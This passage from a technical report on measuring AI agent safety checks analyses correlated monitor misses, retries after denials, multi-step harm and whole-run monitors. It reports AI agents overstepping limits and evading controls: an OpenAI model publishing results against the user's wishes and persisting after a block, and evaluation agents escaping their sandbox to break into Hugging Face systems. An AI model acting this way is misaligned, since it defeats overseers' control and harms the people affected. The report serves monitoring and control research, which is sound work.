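To find out whether some tasks are riskier than others, a developer can run each task twice from the same starting point. If a share p of runs contain a miss and a share p₂ of tasks have a miss in both runs, the correlation between repeats is

ρ = (p₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

For example, if 10% of runs contain a miss and 12 of 200 tasks have a miss in both runs, ρ is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.56. If the runs were independent, about two tasks would have a miss in both. For more than two runs per task, the equivalent measure is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than inconsistency on the same task.

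This correlation can be high for ordinary performance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. The correlation for unsafe actions may differ, so a developer has to measure it separately.

Ignoring dependence between runs makes results look much more precise than they are. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests models on long sequences of requests to simulated online services. The results for its longest tasks include 1,045 runs but only eleven simulated environments, because 19 models attempted each environment five times. GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of its 55 runs. Treating those runs as independent would give a 90% interval of about 63% to 83%, whereas resampling whole environments gave 45.5% to 90.9%.

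A developer can also rerun only the check several times on the same stored action and context. This shows whether a retry after a denial gets a fresh chance of approval. Neither kind of repeat shows whether one step of a run affects another, because a hard task can make repeats highly correlated even if every step is independent.

### A long run and its parts

*APIFlow-Bench* also tests independence within a run more directly. Its long tasks are chains of up to 20 subtasks, which models also attempted separately. If subtasks fail independently, a model's pass rate on a chain should equal the product of its pass rates on the parts. The researchers calculated this product for each model and environment, so that differences between models or environments couldn't create a gap between predicted and observed rates. In nine environments, both rates were about 84% for chains of two subtasks. For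 chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but the observed rate was 74.4%.

Some of this gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final answer and certain earlier results are right, so a model can still pass after an error in the middle that would have failed the subtask if it were tested separately. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to correlated competence, meaning that models that handle the early parts of a chain tend to handle the later ones. It doesn't measure how much each contributes.

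The same comparison would work for unsafe actions if misses were counted by the same rule in the parts of a run and in the whole run. But agreement between the two rates wouldn't prove independence. Differences between runs could make clean long runs more common than independence predicts, while the agent's fading memory of the user's instructions could make them rarer, and the two effects could cancel.

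### Misses that follow other misses

To test whether one miss leads to another, a developer can compare the miss rate on steps that follow a miss with the rate on steps that don't. Comparing the rates before and after a run's first miss doesn't work, because the rate before it is always zero. Rahman and colleagues compared steps in the first way for ordinary errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) did the same for errors in models' reasoning and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. Both studies pool many runs, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the increase.

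Making the comparison within each run removes those differences but introduces a bias in the opposite direction, so independent misses look negatively correlated. For example, if a run of 100 steps has two misses at random positions, its miss rate is 2%. But for each miss, the other 99 steps contain only one more, so the next step is a miss only about 1% of the time.

A shuffle test avoids both problems. The developer keeps the number of misses in each run fixed, moves them to random positions thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled runs have at least as many neighbouring misses as the real ones. For example, two misses in a run of 100 steps are next to each other in 2% of shuffles. Among 50 such runs, the developer should expect one to have neighbouring misses by chance, and would see six or more in fewer than one in 1,000 tests. The developer can also count misses within ten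 or fifty steps of each other as neighbouring, if they choose the distance in advance.

Randomly shuffling the check's misses among a run's unsafe actions tests whether the check fails in clusters. Shuffling them among all the run's steps also detects bursts of unsafe proposals. Before either test, the developer should group retries of a denied action together, because otherwise they would look like separate mistakes that are linked.

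Only runs with at least two misses contribute to this test. If runs average 0.1 independent misses, about one run in 200 contributes. Neighbouring misses can also come from a difficult stretch of work, without one causing the other. To tell whether one miss causes another, the developer can copy the isolated environment when the agent proposes an unsafe action, let the action run in one copy, block it in the other, and compare what happens afterwards. Sinha and colleagues did something similar when they inserted wrong answers into a model's history.

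Some failures may share a hidden cause that lasts for many steps, such as a mistaken belief about who owns a branch. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) proposes a hidden Markov model for failures that cluster over time. In this model, a system is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own failure rate, and moves between them with fixed probabilities. Fitting the model uses the whole sequence of results, so it can detect links between failures that are many steps apart. But a difficult task can produce the same pattern as a bad state, so the model also needs data from repeated tasks to distinguish them.

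### Survival curves

A survival curve shows the share of runs still clean after each step. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates this curve from runs of different lengths. At each step t, it divides the number of first misses by the number of runs that reached that step without an earlier miss. This ratio is the estimated hazard λ_t, and multiplying the values of (1 − λ_t) for all steps so far gives the height of the curve.

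Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs have their first miss within 100 steps, 590 finish cleanly at step 100, and 8 of the remaining 400 have their first miss during the next 100 steps. The hazard is 1% for the first 100 steps and 2% for the second, so the estimated chance of a clean 200-step run is 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.0%. Dividing the 18 misses by 1,000 and subtracting the result from 1 would give 98.2%, because this method counts the 590 short runs as if they had stayed clean for 200 steps.

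If the hazard is constant, a plot of the negative logarithm of the clean share against run length is a straight line. The curve flattens if the hazard falls and steepens if it rises. In this example, the hazard doubles, but with only 18 misses, a difference that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied this method to agents that could claim a reward early or wait for up to 20 steps. It also fitted a regression that gives each step its own baseline hazard and estimates how conditions such as the choice of model raise or lower that hazard. A developer could include the type of task and the number of earlier denials in such a regression.

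The method assumes that runs that end early would have had the same hazard as those that continue. This is doubtful if a user stops an agent that seems confused, or if auto mode pauses after twenty denials, because the riskiest runs then drop out of the data and the remaining runs understate the hazard. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends treating such endings as separate outcomes that compete with the first miss at each step. It notes that statistical methods for this exist, but that evaluations seldom record the outcome of each attempt.

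A straight line doesn't prove independence, because the curve uses only each run's first miss and leaves out everything after it. A curved line is ambiguous, because a mixture of safe and risky runs has a falling hazard even if the risk within each run stays constant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that multiplying single-step confidence scores ignores links between the steps, so even accurate scores can't replace the curve.

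### Unsafe actions planted at random positions

Agents propose few unsafe actions, and reviewers overlook some of them. Developers can solve both problems when testing the check by planting unsafe actions. At a randomly chosen step, the developer sends the check an unsafe action in place of the agent's own, records the verdict and makes sure the action never executes. The developer already knows the correct verdict, and can compare the check's verdicts at early and late steps to see whether it gets worse during a run.

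In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The testers' miss rate rose from 83% to 95%, which would increase the residual rate by only 14% if they were the only check. As a second check behind a classifier, they would catch less than a third as many of its misses late in a session as early on.

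Tiredness is a plausible reason, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late groups were different people. Only testers who went through more than 50 prompts could be in the late group, and they may have been quicker to approve from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the positions. Choosing each position before the session and comparing only testers whose sessions were long enough for either position would remove this difference.

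Auto mode's flat rate is also somewhat uncertain. Even if half the commands had come early and half late, the classifier's miss rate would have had to rise from 11% to about 17% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Judging by the testers' average of 13.6%, most commands probably came early, which would have made a change harder to detect. A developer can test a classifier more precisely by inserting the same unsafe action at several points of one stored run, so that only the preceding history differs.

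A developer can test whether one miss makes another more likely by planting two unsafe actions in each run, a random distance apart. One action per run isn't enough, and the developer must draw each of the two independently from the same set. If the check misses the second more often after missing the first than after catching it, its misses are linked within the run. Planted actions don't measure how often the agent proposes unsafe actions, and they may be easier to catch than the agent's own. A person who notices one may also become more careful.

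### What a non-significant result can rule out

In Yang's study, the rules and Claude Opus both missed the same 7 of 560 unsafe actions. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 7.9. This is only weak evidence of independence, because the 95% interval for a count of seven runs from about 2.8 to 14.4. The true joint miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 times the rate expected under independence.

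Power is the chance that a test detects a link of a given size. The chi-squared value for two checks equals Nφ², where N is the number of unsafe actions and φ is the correlation between misses. An 80% chance of a significant result requires √N × φ to be about 2.8, so N has to be about 7.8/φ². For two checks that each miss 10% of unsafe actions, this gives:

| True joint miss rate | Correlation φ | Unsafe actions needed |
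|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.44 | about 40 |
| 2% | 0.11 | about 640 |
| 1.5% | 0.06 | about 2,500 |
| 1.2% | 0.02 | about 16,000 |

A few hundred cases are enough to detect the strong overlap between language-model judges, but not to detect a joint miss rate 50% higher than it would be if failures were independent. If one in 1,200 steps of ordinary work is unsafe, finding 640 unsafe actions would take about 770,000 steps.

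To show that a link is absent or small, a developer needs an equivalence test, which sets a margin in advance and succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Yang set the margin at odds ratios between 0.5 and 2 and tested four pairs, each made up of the rules and a judge. None passed. For three pairs, the interval would have been too wide even if the estimated odds ratio had been exactly 1. The fourth pair, the rules and Claude Sonnet, had an interval of 0.36 to 1.35, which failed because its lower end was below 0.5.

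That pair failed only because its misses might overlap less than independence predicts, which would make a stack safer. A developer who cares only about the joint miss rate can use a one-sided test of whether the odds ratio is below 2. The rules would have passed this test when paired with Sonnet (upper limit 1.35) or Opus (1.79), but not with the other two judges. This is weaker evidence than a planned one-sided test would give, because the criterion was chosen after the results were known and there was no correction for testing four pairs.

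Yang also tried a margin on the correlation, requiring φ to be below 0.30. All four rule pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was 8.5. That pair passed because φ can't be large when one check misses far fewer actions than the other. GPT-5.5 missed only about 8 of the 560 actions and Sonnet missed 95, so φ would have been 0.27 even if Sonnet had missed all eight of the actions GPT-5.5 missed. Yang had included pairs of judges as a control and rejected the margin when this pair passed.

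Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of chatbot safeguards whose failures were clearly more correlated than the results of two attack runs without safeguards, but their data don't rule out a moderate correlation. Three estimates of the no-safeguard baseline differed by up to 0.094, and the intervals for the pairs' correlations had a median width of 0.343.

A developer often doesn't need to establish independence. The same seven joint misses give a 95% upper limit of 2.6% on the joint miss rate for actions like those in the test, regardless of how the two checks' failures are correlated.

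### Changes of model during the test

A change of model partway through a test can make independent failures look correlated. Suppose two checks run on the same model, and an update halfway through the test raises each check's miss rate from 5% to 15%. Their misses are independent both before and after the update. In the combined data, each check misses 10% of the time and both miss together 1.25% of the time, a quarter more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. If all the long runs came after the update, the higher miss rate would also look like an effect of run length.

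Such changes may not be visible. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that DeepSeek used one model name for successive versions, and that Google offers names that always refer to its latest stable model. In Yang's test, an older version of Opus answered some of the requests. It judged 79% of the unsafe actions in the group about cloud services and similar areas, but only 32% of those in the group used to tune the rules. The rules also did much worse on the cloud services group, so the change of version could have created or hidden a correlation between the rules' misses and Opus's. Yang therefore analysed the two versions separately and found a correlation close to zero for both.

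Requesting a fixed model version does not guarantee consistent results. Yang collected verdicts twice from what was recorded as the same version of Opus. It missed 48 unsafe actions when the tasks were in the prompt and 72 when they were in files. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model with a fixed version, at a low reasoning setting, reasoned before 59% of its answers in June but before none in August. One of the study's measures halved while a related one stayed the same, so an overall average could have hidden the change.

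*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider changing how it runs a model and replacing the model itself. In both cases, an earlier test result no longer describes the system, but the developer can't tell this from the result. The paper recommends recording dates and behavioural anchors as well as the model's name. For a safety check, the anchors could be a fixed set of actions that the developer submits every day, comparing the verdict on each action with the previous day's.

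### Labels from a judge with the same weaknesses

If a language model labels the actions as safe or unsafe, it may miss the same unsafe ones that the checks miss. Suppose two checks both miss the same 50 of 1,000 unsafe actions, and the model also labels 45 of those 50 as safe. If it labels everything else correctly, the joint miss rate appears to be 5 in 955, or 0.5%, instead of 5%.

Labelling errors in the other direction create false links between failures. When the judge labels a safe action as unsafe, two good checks will both correctly allow it, and this counts as a joint miss. Five such errors would account for most of the seven joint misses by the rules and Opus. For the smallest of Yang's three groups of actions, a human reviewer disagreed with 31 of the 224 original labels, and the researchers discarded those cases. This reduces false links, but it probably also removes ambiguous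 actions, the ones that several checks are most likely to miss.

Asking the same judge several times is a poor remedy. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between one model's repeated ratings of the same item on the VerifyBench benchmark, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

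Judges may also get worse as runs get longer. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in recorded runs. The best found it in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell with length. If judges are as unreliable at spotting unsafe actions, a survival curve based on their labels could show a falling hazard because they overlook more misses in long runs. Planting known unsafe actions early and late in the records would reveal this.

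### Shared difficulty

To test whether shared difficulty explains a link between two checks' failures, a developer can sort the actions by type or difficulty and make a two-by-two table for each group. The developer can then combine the odds ratios with the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares actions only within the same group. If every group has an odds ratio near 1, differences between the groups explain the link. Yang did this for the three groups of test actions, and the judges' misses were still linked within them.

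A source of difficulty can explain the link in Anthropic's study only if it affected both the testers and auto mode's classifier. Session length is an unlikely cause because it affected the testers but apparently not the classifier. Differences between the commands are a more likely cause, since both would more readily approve a command that looked less dangerous.

Whether to control for difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. A test meant to predict how many unsafe actions get past a stack in the same kind of work should not control for it, because an action that both checks miss executes whatever the reason. Controlling for difficulty helps a developer decide whether a different kind of check would do better, or predict what happens when the mix of actions changes. The difficulty groups must be based on something other than the verdicts being tested. Grouping actions by a difficulty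 score calculated from other language models could hide a weakness that all the models share.

### A test protocol

A developer can combine these tests as follows:

1. Before collecting data, decide what counts as a step, a miss and a retry, how to score referrals to a person, and how large a link would matter. Six separate tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm if they are independent, so choose one main test.
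2. Log every proposed action, including those that skip the check. Record the run, task and step number, the exact input to the check, its verdict, whether the action executed, and whether it was a retry. For each call, also record the time and the model version that answered. For each run, record why it ended.
3. Submit stored actions in random order, and give every check the same information. A written description of a test action can reveal the answer. On one group of Yang's actions, adding such descriptions reduced a DeepSeek judge's misses from five to zero.
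4. Plant unsafe actions at positions chosen in advance, and have people label a random sample of the other actions without seeing the verdicts.
5. Choose a test for each suspected link, and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs, tasks or scenarios instead of steps.

The following amounts of data give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the stated link if the sampled runs, scenarios or planted actions are independent of one another. More data is needed if many of them are variations on a few ideas.

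| Suspected link | Test | Data needed | Size of link detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks miss the same actions | Two-by-two table | 640 unsafe actions | Joint miss rate of 2% instead of 1% |
| Some tasks are riskier | Repeats | 200 tasks, twice each | Correlation of 0.2 |
| Misses cluster in some runs | Spread of counts | 1,600 runs with 0.1 misses on average | One miss doubles the chance of others |
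| The check gets worse during a run | Planted actions | 200 early and 200 late | Catches fall from 90% to 80% |
| One missed action makes the next more likely | Two planted actions per run | 640 runs | Miss rate of 20% after a miss, 10% overall |
| The hazard rises during a run | Survival curve | 70 first misses | Hazard doubles in the second half |

The last test needs many runs if it relies on natural misses. At a residual rate of one in 7,000 steps, collecting 70 first misses would take about 530 runs of 1,000 steps. Tests with stored or planted actions take much less work, so a developer can repeat them after each change to the model, the policy or the information the check receives. For links the developer lacks the resources to test, Boole's inequality still gives an upper limit on the risk of a run without assuming independence.

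## Harm from sequences in which every step passes

Boole's inequality bounds the probability that an agent executes an unsafe action during a run, but an agent can also do harm without executing one. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves its notes and sends a summary through an outside email service. Each action clearly serves the task, but if the message includes raw customer records, the agent has leaked them.

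*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses the term "safety drift" for runs in which every step is acceptable in its immediate context but the run as a whole violates a safety property, such as "no customer data leaves the company". An attacker can cause this deliberately by dividing a harmful goal into requests that each look plausible, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes.

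### A residual rate of zero

If an agent proposes no unsafe action, q is zero, so the residual rate r = qM is zero too, however bad the check is. If 1% of runs end in a leak of this kind, 1,000 runs contain about ten leaks, and a perfect count of misses still comes to zero. The limit on the share of harmful runs therefore needs a second term:

P(harm) ≤ nr + u,

where u is the share of runs in which acceptable actions add up to harm. Testing a check on single unsafe actions gives no information about u.

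Whether a leak counts towards r or u depends on how much history the policy takes into account. In the example, the leak happens in one step, the email. If the policy forbids outside email after the agent has read customer records, that email is an unsafe action, and a check can block it if the check has a record of the reading. But this rule also blocks a summary from which the agent has removed every personal detail. Claude Code's classifier receives neither read-only lookups nor tool results, so it would have to detect the records in the email itself. Codex's reviewer can see earlier outputs.

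When harm takes two steps, a run that is ten times as long can be more than ten times as likely to cause it. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.1% chance of reading something confidential and a 0.1% chance of sending something outside, and that any sending after a reading is a leak. About 0.5% of 100-step runs then contain a leak, compared with 26% of 1,000-step runs. If the risk per step were the same at both lengths, the figure for 1,000-step runs would be about 4.5%. It is higher because a longer run has more steps at which the agent might send something, and more earlier steps at which it might already have read something confidential.

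### Predicting a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori tried to predict such violations. Their method describes a run by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules then assign the run one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, an agent that has accessed credentials is at the elevated level, and one that has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible is at the violated level.

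They then treat the risk level as a Markov chain, which means that the chance of moving to another level depends only on the current one. From 285 recorded runs, they estimated these chances for a single step:

| Current level | Stays the same | Rises, but no violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 46% | none observed |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 93% | – | 7% |

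Repeating the step gives the chance of a violation within any number of steps. Within five steps, it is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, from the critical level and 46% from the mild level. The mild level has the higher figure because it occurred mostly in tasks that nearly always ended in a violation, while all kinds of task reached the critical level. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each kind of task, higher levels carried higher risk, as expected.

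The data came from 40 tasks in a simulated environment, ten in each of four categories, with Claude Sonnet as the agent. Each task ran about nine times, for a total of 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. The monitor looks up the chance of a violation within the next few steps for the current category and risk level, and flags the run if that chance exceeds a threshold. On 72 runs held back for testing, of which 38 contained a violation, the results were:

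| Monitor | Violating runs flagged (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 17 | 19 |
| Language model, one action at a time | 20 | 13 |
| Language model, with the last three actions | 22 | 16 |
| Markov chain for each category | 36 | 4 |

The Markov monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false alarm rate of 11.8%. But task category alone may explain the whole result. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, compared with only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without checking any actions, would have caught about 36 of the 38 violations in the test and wrongly flagged about 4 of the 34 safe runs, which matches the monitor's detection and false alarm rates.

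The test runs also came from the same 40 tasks as the training runs, so the results don't show how well the method would work on new tasks. The labels depend on which tools the agent used and which files it read, not on what it sent. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the agent may have correctly removed the sensitive parts from some emails labeled as violations. A language model would be right to approve such an email, but the test would count the approval as a miss.

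The risk levels also do not depend on the order of events. An agent that sends a harmless email and then reads a confidential file is rated at least critical, even though it has sent nothing confidential.

The paper concludes that every agent would commit a violation if left unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the model, in which risk never falls, every level has some chance of leading to a higher one, and no state represents a finished task. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. As Dhodapkar and Pishori say, the useful quantity is the chance of a violation within the length of a real task.

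### A long-running model at OpenAI

During real work, the model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use published results that the user had wanted kept inside the company. It also kept trying to obtain other systems' private solutions after a control had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that a check has to consider the outcome a sequence of actions would lead to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

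Both cases show that controls on single actions can fail to prevent an outcome they were meant to prevent, but neither is purely a case of acceptable steps adding up to harm. In the first, the user had ruled out publication, so publishing was itself an unsafe action and counts towards r. In the second, the later steps pursued a goal that a control had just blocked, so they could look harmless only to a check that didn't take the block into account.

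After pausing access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done so far in a run, and checks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

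Before doing so, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It doesn't report the number of situations, the miss rate before or after, or the false alarm rate. An increase in the catch rate from 20% to 60% would fit its description but still leave a miss rate of 40%. OpenAI also notes that a replayed agent doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a replay without harm doesn't necessarily show that the monitor worked.

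The severity ratings may partly reflect luck. One missed command would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop, but it timed out before it took effect. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but without the number of runs in those weeks, outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, adds that the account doesn't explain why the earlier safeguards detected the behaviour only after the fact, which makes it hard to judge how the new ones would handle behaviour nobody has anticipated.

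OpenAI published more figures in October 2026, after a worse incident. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, no monitors for misaligned behaviour were running in those evaluations. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour with its expanded monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the monitors detected another, real escape within 15 minutes.

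The replay shows that an alert could have come early enough to matter. A single detection gives little information about the miss rate, because it is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95% at the usual confidence level. OpenAI had also expanded the monitors in response to the same incident, and Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

### Detection over several steps

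A harmful plan that takes several steps gives a per-step check several chances to notice it. If the plan needs k steps that each look suspicious, and the check misses each one independently with probability m, it misses all of them with probability

m^k.

If a check misses 17% of the steps it should block, a plan with three such steps passes 0.5% of the time. Each additional step of this kind lowers the agent's chance of success because all of them must pass, unlike retries of a single refused action, where one pass is enough.

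Correlation between misses removes much of this gain. The table compares three checks that each miss 10% of suspicious steps. The first misses steps independently. The second misses 82% of the steps in a tenth of all plans and 2% in the rest. The third misses either all the steps of a plan or none.

| Steps k | Independent misses | Some plans harder | Fully linked misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
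| 2 | 1% | 6.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 1.4% | 10% |

The second and third columns are probably closer to practice than the first, because the same model reads the same request at every step. If it mistakes a vague remark for permission to share customer data, it will tend to approve searching for the data, copying it and emailing it for the same reason. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports a similar effect across different monitors, in which false evidence from one source misled only the monitors that read that source.

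The formula also assumes that one denial stops the plan, but an agent may retry. In the earlier example, retrying gets each action through 53% of the time, so the agent would complete a three-step plan about 15% of the time instead of 0.1%. To get the benefit of repeated checks, a developer has to make a denial count against the whole run, for instance by pausing it or sending its history to a reviewer.

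If every step of a harmful plan looks exactly like ordinary work, checking each one hardly helps, even if the results are independent. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the check would approve all ten steps of such a plan 96% of the time, and the few refusals would be accidental.

### The miss rate of a check on the whole run

A check that reads the whole run can compare the email with the file the agent read an hour earlier. It reduces the second term of the limit on harm:

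P(harm) ≤ nr + uv,

where v is the share of harmful sequences that the check fails to stop in time. It may also catch some of the unsafe actions that the per-step check let through, which would lower the first term.

Many reviews of whole runs happen after the actions have executed, so their timing matters. Claude Code reviews a subagent's full history only when the subagent has finished. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI reviews recent activity in its internal use of Codex at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work, and is moving towards intervals of no more than 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 steps in that time. A review every 30 minutes may be soon enough to stop a break-in that takes a day, but too late to recall an email that the agent has already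 sent.

Ordinary task failures often leave more time to catch the error. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its visible consequence typically came much later. According to the annotations, an independent judge who read the evidence the agents ignored would have found the error in 74% of the runs. The researchers didn't rerun the agents with such a judge, so this figure can't be used as a detection rate.

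In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models choose when to intervene. They generated 1,139 runs that each develop from normal work to irreversible harm, and marked the first sign of danger and the step at which the harm becomes irreversible. After every turn, each of 16 models read the history so far and decided whether to stop the agent. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the agent between the two marks and named the right kind of danger in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped the agent too early, before any sign of danger, in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%.

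The low share of late stops isn't evidence of a low miss rate. A monitor that always stopped at the first turn would never be late, but it would make any agent useless. Many of the models seem to have reacted to alarming words, because the smaller ones lost most of their ability to intervene when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones. GPT-4o's score may have been helped by the fact that it produced the first version of the marks that defined a correct answer, although people checked them. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

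Unnecessary stops become a bigger problem in long runs because false alarms add up. In the SafetyDrift test, the language model that judged one action at a time flagged 38% of safe runs. If those runs averaged 8.3 steps and the model's errors were independent, it raised a false alarm on 5.6% of steps. At that rate, false alarms would interrupt almost every run of 100 steps.

The miss rate v is also harder to estimate than m, because there are far fewer cases. At one unsafe proposal per 1,200 steps, 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps contain about 8,300 unsafe proposals. If one run in 1,000 contains a harmful sequence of acceptable steps, the same data contain only ten such sequences. Even if all ten were caught, the 95% upper bound on v would be 26%. Each case also takes longer to label, since a person has to read the run and decide whether its steps together cause harm. OpenAI's *How we measure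 alignment* adds that estimates from real use are difficult because rare failures may take prolonged observation to appear, monitors may miss some of them, and safeguards that block actions hide what the agent would have done next.

Random sampling can help estimate what a monitor misses. In the first layer of OpenAI's expanded system, small classifiers check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity the classifiers don't flag to the second layer, a language model that reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If that sample contained three harmful cases, the best estimate would be 60 in all the unflagged activity, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 175. The estimate would be too low if the second layer missed some of the harmful cases in the sample, so people would have to read part of it too.
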